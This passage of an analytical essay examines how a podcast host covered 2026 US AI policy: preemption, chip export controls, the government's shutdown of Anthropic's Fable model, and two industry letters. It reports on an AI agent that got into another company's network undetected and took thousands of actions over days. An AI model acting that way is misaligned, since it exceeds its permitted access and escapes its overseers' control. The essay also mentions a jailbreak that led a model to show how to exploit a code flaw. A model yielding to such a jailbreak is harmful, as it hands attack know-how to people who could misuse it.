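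| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute | – | Against |
| Neil Chilson, former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission | Notes the rivalry | Notes the rivalry |
| Josh Gottheimer, Democratic congressman | Critical, open to a deal | – |
| Eric Geller, cybersecurity reporter | Critical that it omits cybersecurity | – |
| Joe Allen, on Steve Bannon's *War Room* | Against | – |
| Emily Wilkins, CNBC reporter | Says it needs Democrats like Gottheimer | – |

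Whittemore didn't hide the opposition to the framework. Among the people he quoted on it, critics outnumber supporters three to two, and Gottheimer has the longest quotation. But he quoted Ball last, who called the framework an opening move in a negotiation, and then closed the episode "in that spirit". Allen was also a strange choice of critic from the right. He said the people behind AI want to build machines equivalent to God, which Whittemore himself acknowledged some would see as the far end of the spectrum. The 99 to 1 vote would have been better evidence for Whittemore's claim that the White House's biggest problem was on its right. His selection on Blackburn's bill is plainly lopsided, since he quoted nobody defending it except Blackburn herself.

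Whittemore quoted no state legislator, safety researcher or trade unionist. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, appears only as a congressional candidate whom super PACs (political groups that can spend without limit) are attacking. A tally like this can't show what Whittemore believes, because the framework was three days old and he was drawing on whoever had posted about it.

The coverage of preemption suffers most from this. Whittemore called preemption the longest and most fully articulated of the framework's seven points, then moved on to the reactions without saying which state laws it would override. The only person he quoted on its merits was Gottheimer, who said preemption makes sense only if Congress replaces the state laws with a "truly comprehensive" standard. Whittemore thought the statement left more room for compromise than it seemed to, but he didn't say whether he agreed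 with it.

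## Chip export controls and the 2026 disputes over frontier models

Preemption is a dispute over which American government regulates AI, but export controls, the limits a government puts on selling particular goods or technology abroad, have always been a federal responsibility. Whittemore has followed them since his first summer on the show, and on 31 August 2023 he made them his main story in "The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence". The Commerce Department had stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China the previous October. Officials were now pressing Nvidia and AMD, which design the chips, to stop selling them to some Middle Eastern countries too, in case Chinese companies obtained them there.

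The AI Daily Brief explains the pressure in its episode description as part of an attempt to deny China computing power. That was accurate, but Whittemore didn't say there whether he approved. He had covered possible new chip restrictions in June, and in October he made an episode about the Biden administration's search for ways to keep China from using advanced American models. The government did restrict models in 2026, but the restrictions hurt an American company.

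### Restricting chips or selling them

Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which Chinese factories can't yet make in quantity. Supporters of the controls argue that each year of shortage keeps Chinese labs and the Chinese military behind. Opponents reply that every chip Nvidia is barred from selling becomes a sale for Huawei, its main Chinese rival, which gains the money and customers it needs to improve.

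Whittemore presented both sides in his weekend reading on 12 January 2025, pairing the article by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a Bloomberg column whose headline used DeepSeek to argue that Trump's trade war would be hard to win. Two weeks later, DeepSeek's cheap model set off a panic on Wall Street. Opponents of the controls could argue that they had not stopped DeepSeek, which had trained a strong model on weakened chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Supporters could cite the complaint by DeepSeek's founder that his real problem was the ban on better chips, not money. In a November 2026 episode of The AI Daily Brief, Whittemore included the panic among the ten days that shaped generative AI. It is unknown what he thought it showed about the controls.

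His reaction to the next two decisions is also unknown. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than China had been allowed to buy. The AI Daily Brief ran "The New Politics of AI" between those decisions, around late August. The episode covered Nvidia's halt to production of the H20, a chip it had designed for China. The episode's description calls AI a "geopolitical flashpoint" and contains no argument for either side.

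On 28 July 2026, Whittemore finally gave a verdict on the chip debate, among the headlines of The AI Daily Brief's *Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI—and Against Anthropic* (2026). He described one camp that wanted to slow China down by restricting chips, and another that wanted to flood the country with Nvidia's products and keep it dependent on American technology. He found neither case stronger, saying events had overtaken the choice because China was building its own chip industry at great speed. The newsletter edition of The AI Daily Brief more bluntly calls the debate "over".

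He said American chips made up 90% of China's supply in 2021 and 60% in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley thinks the share could fall to 25% within five years. He also quoted Eric Xu, Huawei's deputy chairman, who said his company would never have done this if the United States hadn't forced it into a corner. Xu may be right, but he has an incentive to tell Washington that its policy has failed.

When the United States stops selling chips to China, the American share falls whether the Chinese replacements are good or bad, plentiful or scarce, so the figures don't show that the debate is over. Quality and output are better measures, and on these Whittemore's own report supports the controls more than his verdict did. Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's. China can't buy the best chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the research firm Bernstein expects it to trail the United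 States through at least 2030, which is roughly what supporters of the controls are hoping for.

He also gave two figures that can't both be right. He said China's entire supply chain produces around 28,000 advanced chips a month, or 336,000 a year, but that Huawei alone expects to ship 1.5 million this year. The monthly figure probably counts wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into many chips.

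### The government takes Fable offline

The US government had already fallen out with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts by the spring. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Is Officially Political* (2026) covered the company's refusal to give up its safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes as significantly more capable than earlier releases.

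Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. Whittemore released an emergency episode. In the episode's description, The AI Daily Brief sounds alarmed, calling the news "stunning", mentioning a backlash from across the AI world and warning of "a major new precedent for government control over frontier AI".

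The law firm Steptoe traced the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit one. Defenders also want such a model to find flaws, so it is hard to say how much danger the government averted. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own systems, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

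Whittemore soon turned to what the shutdown meant for customers. The AI Daily Brief's *The Models Trying to Fill the Fable Gap* covers cheaper models, Chinese open models and ways for companies to avoid depending on a single supplier. The description of the show's *Fable is Back* mentions "lingering policy questions" before turning to advice about what to try first. This focus was natural because many of his listeners had lost a tool they used at work. In the headline of his Fortune newsletter *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) called American AI policy "still a mess".

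A separate executive order that June asked for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but a company that had just seen Fable disappear might not feel free to decline. An October analysis in Lawfare called the combined result a licensing system in practice. No known episode of Whittemore's is mainly about the order, but he discussed it in late July, shortly before the framework's 1 August deadline, and described policy so far that year as "fits and starts and bumbling and reaction".

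### The open-weight letter

While Fable was offline, a Chinese lab released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Forbes wrote in a headline that the bad guys now had a model as powerful as Mythos. Whittemore told listeners to unsubscribe if he ever wrote a headline like that, and said anyone who had used GLM 5.2 knew the claim wasn't true. Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model, followed in July. Officials began discussing whether to ban Chinese open models or sanction companies that copied American systems through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

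On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter defending open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined them over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories conceded that hackers could use open models, but said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams examining a model will find more of its flaws. They defended distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying.

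Whittemore's 28 July episode, which was mainly about this letter, is a good example of how he covers a dispute when he doesn't want to pick a winner. He noted that all the signatories had "a vested interest" in open source. He read out the investor Packy McCormick's delight that $8 trillion of corporate self-interest happened to align with the public's, and a post from Bucco Capital suggesting that the signatories were simply losing to OpenAI and Anthropic. He included the accusation by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, that Anthropic was trying to "kneecap" open source. Then he read comments from several people who admired Anthropic for holding out, including one who said the signatories would look foolish if an open model caused a serious incident. He closed by saying that any policy would have big implications, wherever his listeners stood.

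Most of the discussion was about motives and reputations. Much less of it was about whether a powerful open model helps defenders more than attackers, which a sensible policy depends on. The host's best material on this question was an exchange about beliefs. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had written that nobody can consistently expect human-level AI soon and also support open source. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought most supporters of open models just don't believe in the dangers that people inside the labs expect. If Mollick is right, the companies were arguing from different expectations about the future, and quoting more of them wouldn't have helped much.

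Whittemore also said that most people assumed Anthropic was lobbying behind closed doors for a ban on open models. He offered no evidence beyond the company's public views. Amodei denied it in a blog post that Whittemore read from at length the next day. Amodei wrote that a ban on American businesses using these models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted stricter enforcement of chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

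The last of these gave Whittemore about as direct an opportunity as he had all year to state his view of binding rules, but he didn't say whether companies should have to test their models. He also didn't respond to Amodei that it was too late for chip export controls. He reported that many people who disagreed with the post had found it "reasonable", and quoted the critic Harrison Kinsley, who thought the real danger was a few self-appointed guardians deciding who gets access to intelligence. He asked listeners to keep Kinsley's point in mind.

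### "Pacing the Frontier"

A second letter prompted that episode, The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In the letter, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They believed the labs might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wanted an international effort to make a pause possible, but weren't asking for the pause itself.

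Whittemore spent much of the episode on objections. Steven Sinofsky, an investor, told the signatories to quit if they disliked their work. Others suspected regulatory capture. Adam Thierer, the think-tank analyst whom Whittemore had relied on in March, said a global agreement wouldn't constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable. The newsletter edition of The AI Daily Brief lists several of these objections, including the charge of virtue signalling, and says they all have merit. On air, Whittemore said he did not believe the signatories were virtue signalling, so the newsletter overstates his agreement with the critics.

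Whittemore's own complaint was about Washington. He had just read a post by a lawyer who goes by Prinz, asking why people who had objected to the Fable order now wanted the same government to supervise them. Whittemore called this one of the most "gobsmacking" points. He said American AI policy depended on a few officials and "whatever mood seems to strike the President at any given moment", while people in the labs were imagining a government like the one in *The West Wing*. He was openly frustrated, and added that power, once handed to the government, "does not come back."

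That is too strong as a general rule. Biden's reporting requirement is gone, and the Fable order lasted under three weeks. Anthropic's promise to coordinate its launches did outlast the order, which is the sort of thing he had in mind. He also qualified the claim himself, saying the risk might be worth taking because only governments can do the international coordination that a slowdown would require.

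Whittemore also objected to the signatories' explanation that "competitive pressure" stops any one company from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows alone falls behind. Whittemore accepted that the signatories meant this, but he expected the public to hear that they didn't want to stop making money while their rivals were still making it. He said Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could have written jointly about when a slowdown would be needed and set a date for more talks. Without anything like that, he said, the letter read as "not serious".

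This is good advice, and more demanding than most of what the critics said, but it would still leave out China, as Whittemore knew. He thought the signatories had appealed to the government because of China, since a company can't negotiate with Beijing, and that they should have said so in the letter. The day before the letter appeared, China's Commerce Ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism".

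### His case for optimism

In the episode description, Whittemore suggests that the fierce debate over the letter "may ultimately be a reason for optimism". At the end of the show, he explained that he had long disliked warnings about AI catastrophe because they assumed people would sleepwalk into it. He had always expected alarming moments along the way to alert more and more people. Mythos was one such moment, and the Hugging Face break-in, probably the main cause of the letter, was another. OpenAI's agent had taken about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, too many for investigators to reconstruct by hand. Altman said the company had paused training. Whittemore concluded that letters like this one "significantly decrease the chance that the worst scenarios come to pass".

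He compared it to the stock market, where he thinks constant talk of an AI bubble makes a catastrophic one less likely, an idea he had devoted an episode to only days before. The comparison is weak even for markets. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan worried publicly about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and technology shares kept rising for more than three years before they crashed. The comparison is weaker for AI. Prices fall when enough investors fear a bubble and sell, but researchers who fear a race can sign a letter and go back to work, since everyone in a prisoner's dilemma can recognize the danger and still race.

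Whittemore had made much the same point earlier in the episode, when he said that calling for action isn't the same as taking it. His other evidence was that Washington was now full of AI bills and proposals, but he granted that whether they were any good was "a totally different question". This argument depends almost entirely on their quality. Washington did respond to Mythos, but one result was the kind of policymaking he had just criticized at length.

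His argument has some merit. OpenAI changed its behaviour by pausing training after an incident from which everyone could recover, and if most failures are like that, people will get several chances to learn. But OpenAI's agent got out without anyone noticing and spent days inside another company's network. A more capable agent might give less warning or do irreversible damage, and Whittemore didn't explain why recoverable incidents should keep coming before irreversible ones. If public worry does reduce the danger, some of the credit belongs to the people he had mocked two weeks earlier for predicting doom.

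### The autumn

Whittemore returned to regulation on 11 October in The AI Daily Brief's *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026). A chapter of about three minutes, "Self-Regulation Versus Government Oversight", comes between one on cheap and sovereign models and one on local opposition to data centres. He had put nearly the same choice to listeners in November 2023. According to its description, the episode covers who should regulate AI and how the questions have changed, but the description doesn't include his answer. His views on the autumn's resignations from the labs, the further break-ins by AI agents and Anthropic's draft bill are also unknown.

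Between March and August, Whittemore's opinion of the government changed more than his opinion of binding rules. In March he was sympathetic to the White House's plan to leave AI to existing regulators. By late July, after the Fable order, he thought it naive to expect competence from the same administration. He had also come to take rogue agents seriously as a present problem, and his August call for safeguards based on observed failures is compatible with a law. But he isn't known to have endorsed a specific legal duty on frontier model developers at any point in the year, even when he read aloud Amodei's proposal for one.
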